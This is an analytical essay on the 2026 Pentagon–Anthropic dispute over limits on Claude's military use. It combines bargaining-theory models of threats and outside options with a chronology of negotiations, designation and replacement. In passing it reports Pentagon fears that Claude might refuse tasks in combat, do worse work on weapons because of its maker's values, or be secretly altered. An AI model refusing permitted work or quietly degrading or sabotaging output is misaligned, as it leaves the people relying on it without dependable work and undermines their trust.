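Splitting a missile order gives each factory less practice, but AI avoids this problem because copying software costs almost nothing. The buyer does have to pay twice for the expensive parts, which are testing, security approval and training. A rival model is more a near substitute for A's than a copy of it, like a different weapon that can do much the same job. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, describes how near substitutes hold down prices without a formal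 contest: if one system becomes too expensive, the armed service buys fewer and orders more of the other.

### When a rival does change the limits

So far, A could always keep its limits by cutting its price. Now suppose the price is fixed at 15, which may be closer to the real dispute, since that was mainly about permitted uses. Suppose also that accepting A's limits leaves the buyer another 6 points worse off, because the precedent will lead every other supplier to ask for limits of its own.

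If A insists on the limits, the buyer gets 73 (94 − 15 − 6). The buyer accepts this when B is worth 60, but would rather switch when B is worth 75. A then drops its limits, because it would get 5 (the price of 15 less the cost of 10) by keeping the contract and nothing by losing it.

Nash's rule gives the same winners if these are the only two deals on offer. With B at 60, a deal with limits gives the buyer a gain of 13 and A a gain of 15, for a product of 195. A deal without limits gives gains of 25 and 5, for a product of 125. With B at 75, the buyer gains nothing from a deal with limits, so only the deal without limits is left.

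The precedent cost reduces the joint value of a deal with limits from 94 to 88, which is below the 90 available without them. If the price were negotiable, the buyer would pay A to drop the limits, however weak B was. The fixed price rules out that payment, so the outcome depends on B's quality. Without the precedent cost, the buyer would get 79 from A with the limits and would stay with A even if B were worth 75.

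In this version, each month of integration work brings B closer to the 73 points at which the buyer stops tolerating A's limits. A should therefore want to settle early, and the buyer should want to wait unless it immediately needs the uses A forbids.

### A risk finding as a threat

Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a blog post written during the dispute, lists three ways a buyer in the Pentagon's position can pressure a supplier: cancelling the contract, using the Defense Production Act (a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it) and designating the company a supply chain risk. Only cancellation is an outside option in the economists' sense. Understanding AI's *The Pentagon is making a mistake* argues that a government that dislikes Anthropic's rules should cancel the contract and choose another provider.

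Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither person can affect the other's welfare without consent. Buying from B is consistent with this assumption, since A loses the sale but keeps its other customers. The assumption rules out a designation, which can drive those customers away too and may leave A worse off than if it had never met the buyer.

Suppose A would lose 50 points from a designation and the buyer would lose 5, in disruption and lawsuits, while B is worth 60. The price can move again and there is no precedent cost. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory to cover threats. Each side commits to what it will do if there is no agreement, and those threats become the starting point for the split. Without a deal, the buyer would have 55 and A would have minus 50, a total of 5. A deal with limits is worth 94, and each side gets half of the 89-point gain, or 44.5.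 The buyer ends up with 99.5 and A with minus 5.5, which means A would be paying the buyer to use its model.

| Situation, with a flexible price and limits kept | Buyer, Nash split | A, Nash split | Buyer, outside option principle | A, outside option principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B worth 60 | 77 | 17 | 60 | 34 |
| B worth 75 | 84.5 | 9.5 | 75 | 19 |
| B worth 60, and the buyer threatens designation | 99.5 | −5.5 | 60 | 34 |

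The buyer gains half the difference between the harm to A and the harm to itself, which here is half of 45. A rival could not help the buyer as much, because B would have to be worth 105 for the buyer to get 99.5 points through competition alone, and then nobody would want A's model.

In practice a supplier is unlikely to pay a ministry for the chance to serve it, so the pressure will probably fall on the contract terms. With the price fixed at 15, a precedent cost of 6 and B still worth only 60, Nash's rule favoured keeping the limits before the threat. With the threat in place, a deal with limits gives gains of 18 and 65, for a product of 1,170, while a deal without them gives 30 and 55, for a product of 1,650. The rule now favours dropping the limits, a concession the buyer could not yet have won with B alone.

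### Would the buyer carry it out?

All of this assumes that A believes the threat. In the last row of the table, the outside option principle gives the same result as it would without any mention of designation. A buyer that has decided to leave would get 60 by going quietly to B and 55 by designating A first, so it would not designate A. Shavell and Spier (2002) likewise conclude in *Threats Without Binding Commitment* that a threat cannot extract money if carrying it out would leave the person making it worse off and that person is not committed to it.

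The buyer can get around this by committing itself. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives the example of someone who would pay $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. If the bet is binding and the seller knows about it, the seller has reason to believe he will refuse a higher price. Governments more often stake their reputation. A minister who publicly announces a deadline will look weak if it passes without action. In the example with A, once A has refused, the buyer could still accept the ordinary deal worth 77, which is 22 better than the 55 it gets by designating. The damage to its reputation from backing down would therefore have to be worth more than 22 points before designation became the better choice.

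Schelling also noted that an agent may be tougher than the person he represents, either because his instructions are hard to change or because his own incentives differ. Both could apply to a defence department. Hegseth's January memorandum on the any-lawful-use term left the Pentagon's negotiators less room to concede, and the official who signs a designation doesn't personally pay for retraining thousands of analysts. A department bargaining with several AI companies has another reason to carry out a threat against one of them, since the others are watching.

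People sometimes carry out threats even when doing so hurts them. In the *Credible Threats* (2025) experiments, participants who had communicated a threat were more likely to inflict punishment that was costly to themselves, and the threats deterred others from exploiting them.

However, a cost of 5 may be too low. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* argued that the episode made American AI a riskier choice for defence contractors than Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. A designation also weakens the buyer's position in its next negotiation with B, because the buyer can no longer turn to A.

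If the buyer would instead gain from designating A, for instance because it sincerely believes that A is dangerous, its threat to do so is credible. But giving in may not help A. Dropping the usage policy would not end a fear of sabotage, so a supplier under that suspicion has no reason to sign.

Even a supplier that could protect itself from a threat by making a concession might have to keep making them. In an earlier version of their paper, Shavell and Spier (1995) considered a threat that benefits the person who carries it out. If the game has a known last round, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If it has no fixed end, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the prospect of more payments keeps the threatener from acting. An AI company in that position could concede its weapons limit this year and its surveillance limit the next.

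### Why a supplier may still refuse

Under the fixed price, A gets 5 points if it drops its limits. Suppose that giving way in public would also damage its reputation, on top of the 10 points already counted. If A would lose only the contract by refusing, it will refuse when this extra damage exceeds 5 points. If refusing also brings a designation that takes away 50 points, the damage would have to exceed 55. The threat of designation should therefore make most suppliers give way, but a company that has built its name on safety might still refuse.

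Courts lower that figure. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that a judge will strike down the designation before it does any harm, the expected cost falls from 50 to 20, and A will refuse if the damage to its reputation exceeds 25. Williamson makes roughly this point when he writes that the possibility of going to court limits the threats that parties can make. The speed of the ruling matters a lot, because customers who leave during the lawsuit may not come back.

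A supplier can commit itself, just as a buyer can. Schelling observed that a negotiator with many other deals to make can plausibly say that a concession in one would have to be repeated in the rest. A published usage policy works this way, because every customer can see whether the company has abandoned it. Schelling warned that deadlock becomes more likely when both sides commit themselves at once. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a later model by Vincent Crawford in which negotiators are unsure how hard it will be to back down. In this model, talks can fail even though a deal would benefit both sides, and making it harder to back down does not necessarily make failure rarer.

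### What the example leaves out

Real negotiators don't know each other's numbers. The buyer has an incentive to exaggerate how good B is, and A has an incentive to exaggerate what it would lose by dropping its limits. If announcing that B was ready always raised the buyer's share from 77 to 84.5, every buyer would announce it. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2022) proved a more general result. When each side's alternative is private but both know that a deal is better, a procedure that always ends in agreement cannot, under fairly broad conditions, give anyone more for having a better alternative. Claims about alternatives can therefore affect the terms only if the talks might fail. A buyer with a good rival supplier may do better to show that supplier's system working than to talk about it.

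Threats can also backfire when the target's costs are hidden. *Threats and Promises* (Eaton and Engers, 1994) showed that trying to influence someone gives them a reason to mislead you about their costs, and may even encourage the behaviour you wanted to stop. If the Pentagon reduced its pressure whenever a supplier seemed willing to accept losses to keep its limits, other suppliers would have a reason to adopt strict limits and defend them loudly.

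The example also has only one buyer. A's fallback, set at zero there, is really the value of all its other business, which the dispute can raise or lower. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store when OpenAI accepted a Pentagon deal that Anthropic had refused. If such gains last, refusing costs less than the example implies. But they may not last, and consumers who download an app don't replace large companies that drop a supplier to keep their defence contracts.

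Political motives are harder to put into points. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) described the dispute as a sign of how far the Trump administration would go to make big technology companies comply. An administration with that aim might want to punish one company as a lesson to the others, whatever happened to the contract. The 5-point loss that makes the threat of a designation hard to believe would then become a gain, and A could not remove the threat by offering a lower price or a better safety test.

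## What happened in the talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic?

The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's limits for about ten months before it objected to them. American intelligence and defence agencies began using the model through Palantir in November 2024, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, approved Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. The two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, followed in July. In August Anthropic agreed to supply Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

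Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that defence officials had called Claude "far and away the best" AI model. Anthropic was suing the government and had an interest in quoting praise, but Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced the designation.

Emil Michael, who became the Pentagon's chief negotiator, took charge of its AI work in August 2025. He then began scrutinising Anthropic's contracts, some dating from the Biden administration, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon’s chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026).

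### The demand for all lawful uses

In September 2025, during the talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon insisted for the first time on using Claude for all lawful purposes. It wanted every restriction removed from every version of the model.

Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that its drafts would still allow missile defence. Amodei also told Michael that he would respect a decision to choose another supplier, and he offered more than once to have Anthropic help move the Pentagon off Claude in an orderly way.

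Anthropic gave up some leverage by offering a handover, because a supplier can exploit a customer's dependence by making it hard to leave. The loss was small, because the Pentagon had no other model ready in its classified cloud and leaving would have been slow even with Anthropic's help.

The surveillance limit led to a disagreement about what the law already forbids. Michael said on the *All-In* podcast in March that the Pentagon is "not allowed to legally spy on Americans", as quoted in Mint's *Pentagon vs Anthropic*. If he is right, Anthropic's limit added no protection and only gave a company a say in the matter. Amodei had told him by email that American law does permit domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei was worried, for example, that AI can combine location records,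 browsing histories and social connections, each fairly harmless alone, into a detailed picture of any citizen's life.

Both men could be partly right. It may be illegal to wiretap someone but legal to analyse records about them that anyone can obtain. In that case, a contract term allowing any lawful use would permit what Amodei feared, and the Pentagon could do it without breaking its promise to obey the law.

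### The missile question

The emails between Amodei and Michael in the court record run from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The men discussed the two limits at length and exchanged draft contract language. They also met on 4 December, and the two sides still disagree about what Anthropic said around that time.

Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic would refuse to help, because of its rule on autonomous weapons, if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could stop them. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported two versions of the answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defence from the rule.

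Michael repeated the first version in a court declaration in March, writing that the department would have had to "call Anthropic in real time" for permission to cross one of the limits. Anthropic's spokesman called the accusation "patently false" and said that every draft the company had proposed would have allowed missile defence. The company also denies ever asking for a role in approving operations. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

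Michael's declaration is evidence too, although he wrote it for a lawsuit more than three months after the meeting. The two versions may also differ less than they seem to. An executive asked about an emergency use that the contract forbids might say "call us" as a reassurance, meaning that the company would of course agree. An officer with missiles in the air would hear that he needed a company's permission.

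Michael's better argument, which does not depend on that conversation, was that exceptions don't work because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He had described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves the United States 90 seconds to respond, when a human operator might be unable to tell by eye what to shoot at. Anthropic offered an exception for that case. He raised drone swarms, and by his account Anthropic offered another. A senior Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception."

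This is a serious objection to any list of forbidden uses, because officers plan around what they know they can do. A permission that arrives after three months of negotiation is no use to them. Anthropic could answer that a list of two items is about as predictable as a contract can be. Amodei told the department that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation.

Some of Michael's examples suggest that a compromise was possible. He described an interceptor hitting a missile in space and a laser shooting down drones over a base where people are sleeping, and neither need kill anyone. A general permission to defend against uncrewed weapons would have covered both. But Michael rejected the premise of such a permission, writing to Amodei that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons.

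The issue of armed drone swarms was harder to resolve. Michael wanted "a reliable, steady partner" to work with him on autonomous weapons as they became practical. Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable to kill without human control and could not honestly promise to be that partner. But it offered to collaborate on research into making AI more reliable for defence, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’* (2026).

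### A memorandum and a raid

Hegseth's strategy memorandum of 9 January made the demand on Anthropic a rule for every supplier, in a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He was using both the government's power as a customer and Anthropic's rivals to put pressure on the company. The rivals would now have to accept the clause to win new business, so Anthropic could not expect any of them to hold out for similar limits.

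Earlier that month, American forces had captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. An Anthropic employee later asked Palantir about Claude's role in the raid. Albergotti reported that a senior Palantir executive took the question as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon about it.

Michael told the podcast that he had wondered what would happen if "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" in the next fight and left American forces at risk. Fortune (2026) reported that the extent of the military's reliance on Claude shocked him, and that he took the problem to Hegseth.

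Anthropic says the inquiry was routine and denies expressing any concern about the raid. The government's evidence in California did not establish whether the inquiry was about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use, and he wrote in his own memorandum that the existing contract clearly permitted it. Before the designation, Amodei confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

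Those facts weaken the claim that Anthropic was interfering in an operation, but they don't address Michael's fear. He had learned that troops were relying on a model whose behaviour another organisation had shaped, and that he had no equal replacement ready. If the model refused a task because of its training, it could endanger the troops even if everyone at Anthropic approved of the mission. A contract term allowing any lawful use would not prevent that, but testing the model on combat tasks and having a second model available would help.

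### Arguing by email and in the press

After several weeks of silence, Michael wrote to Amodei in January that he hoped they were "closer to engaging with your revised POV". Amodei repeated his limits and explained them in detail in an email on 15 January. He wrote that they came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running its operations.

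The Next Web reported that Michael called the proposed guardrails "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles". In another message, he asked the company to trust the Pentagon and its principle of lawful use. Lin later pointed out that Michael had said nothing in that message about distrusting Anthropic, although the government made loss of trust one of its main reasons for the designation.

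By then both sides were also arguing in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on 12 February he discussed the subject in an interview with the *New York Times*. Hegseth said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then forbid it to "do Department of War things". Both men mentioned the "noise" in their emails, and Amodei complained about statements by senior officials.

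Michael later said that Anthropic had turned the talks into "a PR game" because it was losing the intellectual argument, and had picked the most inflammatory issues, robot weapons and mass surveillance. The publicity did help the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amodei's stance had won support from employees and could help recruit idealistic engineers before an expected stock market listing. But Anthropic had been writing about these dangers for years, and in private it had refused to move on the same two issues. Publicity also made it harder for both sides to retreat, as Schelling's work on commitment would predict. Amodei could not quietly drop a red line after describing it to a newspaper, and Hegseth had told the public what kind of model he would refuse to buy.

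On 15 February, Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings. He wrote in an email that the exchange of legal drafts might have obscured some of what Anthropic intended (Internal Tech Emails, *Anthropic and Dario Amodei*, 2026). Eight days later the talks remained deadlocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026).

### The meeting on 24 February

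Amodei travelled to Washington to meet Hegseth. The most detailed account of the meeting comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, who attended it. The government did not dispute her account, according to the federal court for the Northern District of California.

By her account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said he would love to work with the company, but that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", which had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. He did not say that Claude was unsafe, insecure or open to tampering. Amodei repeated that the Pentagon could use Claude to automate missile defence. A person who described the meeting to the Associated Press said the tone was cordial but Amodei did not relax his two limits, PBS News reported.

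Hegseth ended by giving Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

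The remark about other vendors invoked the Pentagon's outside option, and it was partly a forecast. An official told Albergotti that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had already agreed to provide its Grok model for classified work and that other developers were close. If those models had been ready to replace Claude that week, Hegseth could have bought one instead. The two threats relied on powers that only a government has, and they would work even if every rival were months behind.

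The two threats also imply opposite views of the supplier. A designation implies that Anthropic's products are a danger to be kept out of national security systems, whereas using the Defense Production Act would imply that the country cannot do without them. Anthropic's lawyers called the combination paradoxical. Lin took the threat to use the Act as a sign that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage, since nobody would force a suspected saboteur to keep delivering software.

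The government could reconcile the two by saying that the model was valuable and the danger came from the contract terms. It could then remove the danger by dropping the supplier or by keeping it and overriding its terms. That position is coherent and fits what Hegseth asked for, but it does not account for a fear the Pentagon put in writing a week later, that Anthropic might secretly alter its models.

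The two threats would also have affected the bargaining differently. A designated supplier loses customers but keeps its limits, and the Pentagon loses the model. Under compulsion, the Pentagon would get the model without the limits, so refusing would no longer protect them and the supplier might as well settle. In theory, that makes compulsion the more believable threat, because the Pentagon would lose less by carrying it out.

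Compelling Anthropic under the Act had two practical weaknesses. Albergotti noted that Anthropic could have argued in court that the situation did not justify using the Act, or that the Act does not apply to software. The Pentagon would also have needed willing engineers at Anthropic to train the next version. Albergotti still thought compulsion was the most likely outcome, partly because it would let Anthropic comply without appearing to have given in. Hegseth instead carried out the threat that would lose him access to the model.

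### The deadline

The last drafts did not settle the surveillance question. In an email that The Next Web dates to the day before the designation, Amodei told Michael that the Pentagon's wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". According to a summary by the news site Coinlive, Amodei wrote in an internal memo that the department had proposed, near the end of the talks, deleting a clause on the "bulk acquisition and analysis of data". This is Amodei's version, reported second-hand. If it is accurate, the remaining disagreement was over a few words that covered most of what he was worried about.

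On 26 February Amodei publicly refused the ultimatum. He wrote that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that the department was entitled to choose contractors that shared its vision. But he said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree to the demand. That night Michael wrote on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the military personally.

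President Trump posted his response at 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. If Anthropic did not help during that period, he wrote, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, directed the department to designate it, and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months and described the decision as final.

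Neither post cited a statute. Together they directed state power at Anthropic's business with parties outside the talks, before a very large audience. Trump's threat to compel help during the phase-out also partly preserved the Defense Production Act threat after Hegseth had chosen designation.

The same day, OpenAI announced its own agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The Decoder reported that Amodei told his staff that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was weakening public support for Anthropic and so making it easier for the administration to punish the company. He saw that a rival could affect public opinion as well as the Pentagon's choice of supplier. Anthropic's refusal would look less reasonable if another safety-minded company appeared satisfied with the department's terms.

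### "I think we are very close here"

The negotiations continued after the announcements. Michael finished the internal risk memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language. He wrote that he had reviewed Anthropic's latest draft with the department's lawyers, and added, "I think we are very close here". He hoped the new wording would work, because he was running out of time. Later that day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letters.

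On 5 March, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) raised the possibility of a settlement, but Michael wrote on X the same day that there was no active negotiation with Anthropic. Axios' *How Anthropic's Pentagon deal could get revived* (2026) reported that many people at the company or advising Amodei believed they had been "within inches of a deal".

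Lin found it difficult to reconcile Michael's email with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as a hostile company and an unacceptable threat. The government argued that the Pentagon would not have kept negotiating if the designation had been a punishment for Anthropic's public statements. Lin answered that the private negotiation, which seemed likely to succeed, was separate from the public punishment, and that the Pentagon might have signed a deal once the punishment was over.

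Another explanation, more favorable to Michael, is that the danger came from the contract terms. He could then sincerely call Anthropic a risk on Monday and hope by Wednesday to remove that risk with a new contract. A supplier facing a deadline and designation may offer wording it had refused before. But under this explanation, the designation was a bargaining tool as well as a security measure, and a few paragraphs of agreed text would have been enough to mitigate the risk.

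It isn't clear why the deal fell through. On 4 March the technology news site The Information published the internal memo in which Amodei attacked OpenAI's agreement as "safety theater" and accused the Pentagon and OpenAI of lying. The government later cited the article in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Hegseth had signed the designation the day before the article appeared, so the article cannot have caused it, though it may have ended any remaining goodwill.

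Positions hardened after that. Someone familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios in late March that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted "any lawful use". Axios also reported more inventive ideas for a settlement, including one in which Anthropic would agree to rules ensuring lawful use and donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. A donation would not make Claude safer for the military, so an official who lifted the designation in exchange would be trading a risk finding for a political favour. There is no sign that either side formally proposed this settlement.

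Negotiations with the Pentagon cooled after Anthropic sued on 9 March, according to Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026). But other parts of the government were becoming more interested in the company. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is especially good at finding security flaws in software, and Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports around that time said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying Mythos. Anthropic now had something officials wanted, and they could use it without settling the argument about weapons. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

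### What the Pentagon still objects to

Michael has given several reasons for the designation, and they don't all have the same remedy. The broadest is command authority. He said on the podcast that "it's our province to decide how we fight and win wars," as long as the methods are lawful. Anthropic says it agrees, and that it has never objected to a particular operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. But it reserves the right not to sell for two purposes, and Michael thinks a supplier already inside the military's systems takes over part of the military's decision by reserving that right.

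He also argued in March that Anthropic's values might affect the quality of Claude's work. He said Boeing could use Claude to build commercial jets but not fighter jets, because he did not trust what a model "so wedded" to its maker's policy preferences might produce. He also did not want Lockheed Martin to use it to design weapons for him. He warned on CNBC that month of "ineffective weapons, ineffective body armor" if a supplier's preferences were "baked into the model". He denied that the designation was punitive.

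This would be a good reason for exclusion if Claude did worse work on weapons than on other engineering. The Pentagon could check by giving Claude and a rival model the same design problems and having engineers compare the answers. Michael did not offer such results in either interview.

By November, his complaint to CNBC was simply that Anthropic's terms of service rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He made it the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq, according to Freedom Bunker. He added that a federal appeals court had confirmed the risk, referring to the D.C. Circuit's September ruling.

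Michael's description of the terms is harder to confirm. When Lin described the Pentagon's version of the policy, she named only the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. She did not mention battlefield management or weapons development. Anthropic concedes in its own brief that the policy prohibited other things, so Michael may be describing restrictions in the existing contract. He may also mean the stricter commercial policy, which could bind a weapons maker that bought Claude directly.

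In either case, these restrictions are not why the talks failed. Anthropic had offered to drop most of its limits, and the two it kept do not prohibit a contractor from designing a missile or a headquarters from tracking its own units. If battlefield management and weapons development are now the main obstacle, Anthropic could largely remove it by putting its earlier offer into a contract. That would not address Michael's objection in March that he did not want Lockheed Martin using Claude to design weapons, whatever the terms allowed.

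## How replaceable was Anthropic, and what terms did its rivals accept?

When Hegseth told Amodei in February that he had many other vendors, none of them was ready to take over Claude's classified work. By October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude altogether. Its new suppliers had agreed to allow lawful use without Anthropic's conditions. However, OpenAI, which has published parts of its contract, also obtained limits that overlap with those Anthropic wanted.

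### February: a choice on paper

In February 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with four AI developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It already had an alternative to Claude for ordinary office work. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini went live on GenAI.mil in December 2025 and that the dispute ended a plan to add Claude.

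In classified work, however, Claude had been the only model until very recently, partly because of its rivals' own choices. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports Michael saying that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" while other AI companies were slower to send engineers to work inside large organisations. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

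News of xAI's agreement to supply its Grok model for classified systems came out on 23 February, and OpenAI announced its own four days later. Replacing Anthropic would still take time. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that a senior official had conceded in February that dropping the company would require "an orderly replacement". In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

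Being hard to replace gives a supplier leverage only if it might actually withdraw. Anthropic should have had the most leverage at this point, but it had offered to keep serving the Pentagon through a handover, and Trump's threat of civil and criminal consequences then made withdrawing dangerous. The Pentagon could therefore designate Anthropic in March and still have Claude in April, so the designation harmed the Pentagon much less than the lack of a replacement would suggest.

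### Removing Claude

Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered the removal on 6 March. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify contractors, who had 180 days to confirm compliance in writing. Davies prohibited waivers, and only she could grant temporary exemptions, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a risk mitigation plan and show that it had no viable alternative. These details come from TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade associations filed in support of Anthropic.

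Under that exemption, how much risk the Pentagon would accept depended on what rivals could do. A unit with a good mitigation plan might have kept Claude in March, when nothing else could do the job, but the same plan would no longer be enough once another model was ready. This makes some sense, since it's reasonable to accept more risk when there is no alternative. It also means that a rival's progress could end the use of Claude even if Claude became no more dangerous.

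Maven, the Palantir platform that analyses intelligence and helps choose targets, was probably one of the hardest systems to change. According to CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*, Palantir had built many of its prompts and workflows with Anthropic's tools, and would have to install another model and rebuild parts of the software. Later in March the Pentagon reportedly made Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier to adopt across the military. Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026) noted that Maven was still using Claude at the time.

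The restriction covers anything a company uses to perform an affected contract, so other contractors had to check the products they sold and also whether Claude had written any of their code or tested any of their software. TechNet and the other associations told the court that firms often could not easily tell. They said that replacing Claude would in some cases take at least six months of development and training to reach the same level of security, and that the Pentagon was asking some contractors to start complying within days or weeks.

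The associations had members who used Claude and wanted the court to overturn the designation, so they had reason to stress the cost. The cost varied, as Harris and Cho cite early reports that some defence contractors dropped Anthropic's models at once while others waited to see how the dispute would end. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned that federal contractors relying on Claude still faced legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic won its challenge. The Pentagon may eventually pay some of these costs through higher prices, but Hegseth did not need to find the money before he made the threat.

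His six-month deadline passed in late August. On 5 October, just over seven months after the announcement on X, an official told the BBC that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Several people familiar with the matter said the department was still using Claude the week before, for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran.

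Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, took the delay as evidence that such tools are "not just plug and play". But the delay doesn't prove that no rival could have done the work. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set the deadline, and few commanders would replace a working intelligence tool during a campaign if they could wait. That reluctance also makes a supplier harder to replace, especially in wartime.

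### Eight agreements in May

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, at Impact Level 6 and the more sensitive Impact Level 7. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes all eight as leading frontier AI companies, but they could not all replace Claude:

- OpenAI, Google and SpaceX each had a frontier model. SpaceX had absorbed xAI, so its model was Grok.
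- Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are large cloud providers. Amazon's cloud had carried Claude.
- Nvidia is best known for the chips that run AI, although it also releases models.
- Reflection, a start-up, had yet to release a model to the public by July, as the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a letter asking Hegseth why the Pentagon had chosen it.

That left OpenAI, Google and xAI as realistic replacements. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in military use before the May agreements. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from all three companies as substitutes for Claude in June.

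The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. Michael had made the same point in March, when he said he wanted every company on the same terms "because I need redundancy". This would be a sound reason to sign several suppliers even without the dispute with Anthropic. But officials also hoped the agreements would push Anthropic to drop its reservations about "any lawful use", according to a *New York Times* report that Warren quoted.

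### Who had taken over by December

The Pentagon gained more models for unclassified work over the summer. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini there on 31 August, with approval for sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon expected staff to use ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

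On the classified side, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was well placed to know because Palantir runs Maven, but he also had reason to say the change had gone smoothly. In April, the trade associations had reported that many of their members could not find a viable substitute for Claude in some tasks. Either the rivals had improved a lot in six months, or Palantir's work was easier to transfer than theirs.

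Army Captain Ryan Hetrick said in November that an AI agent his team had built cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. His team uses GenAI.mil and Maven, among other platforms. His figures compare the agent with doing the work by hand, so they don't show whether the new models are as good as Claude. A fair comparison would need the same tasks run on both.

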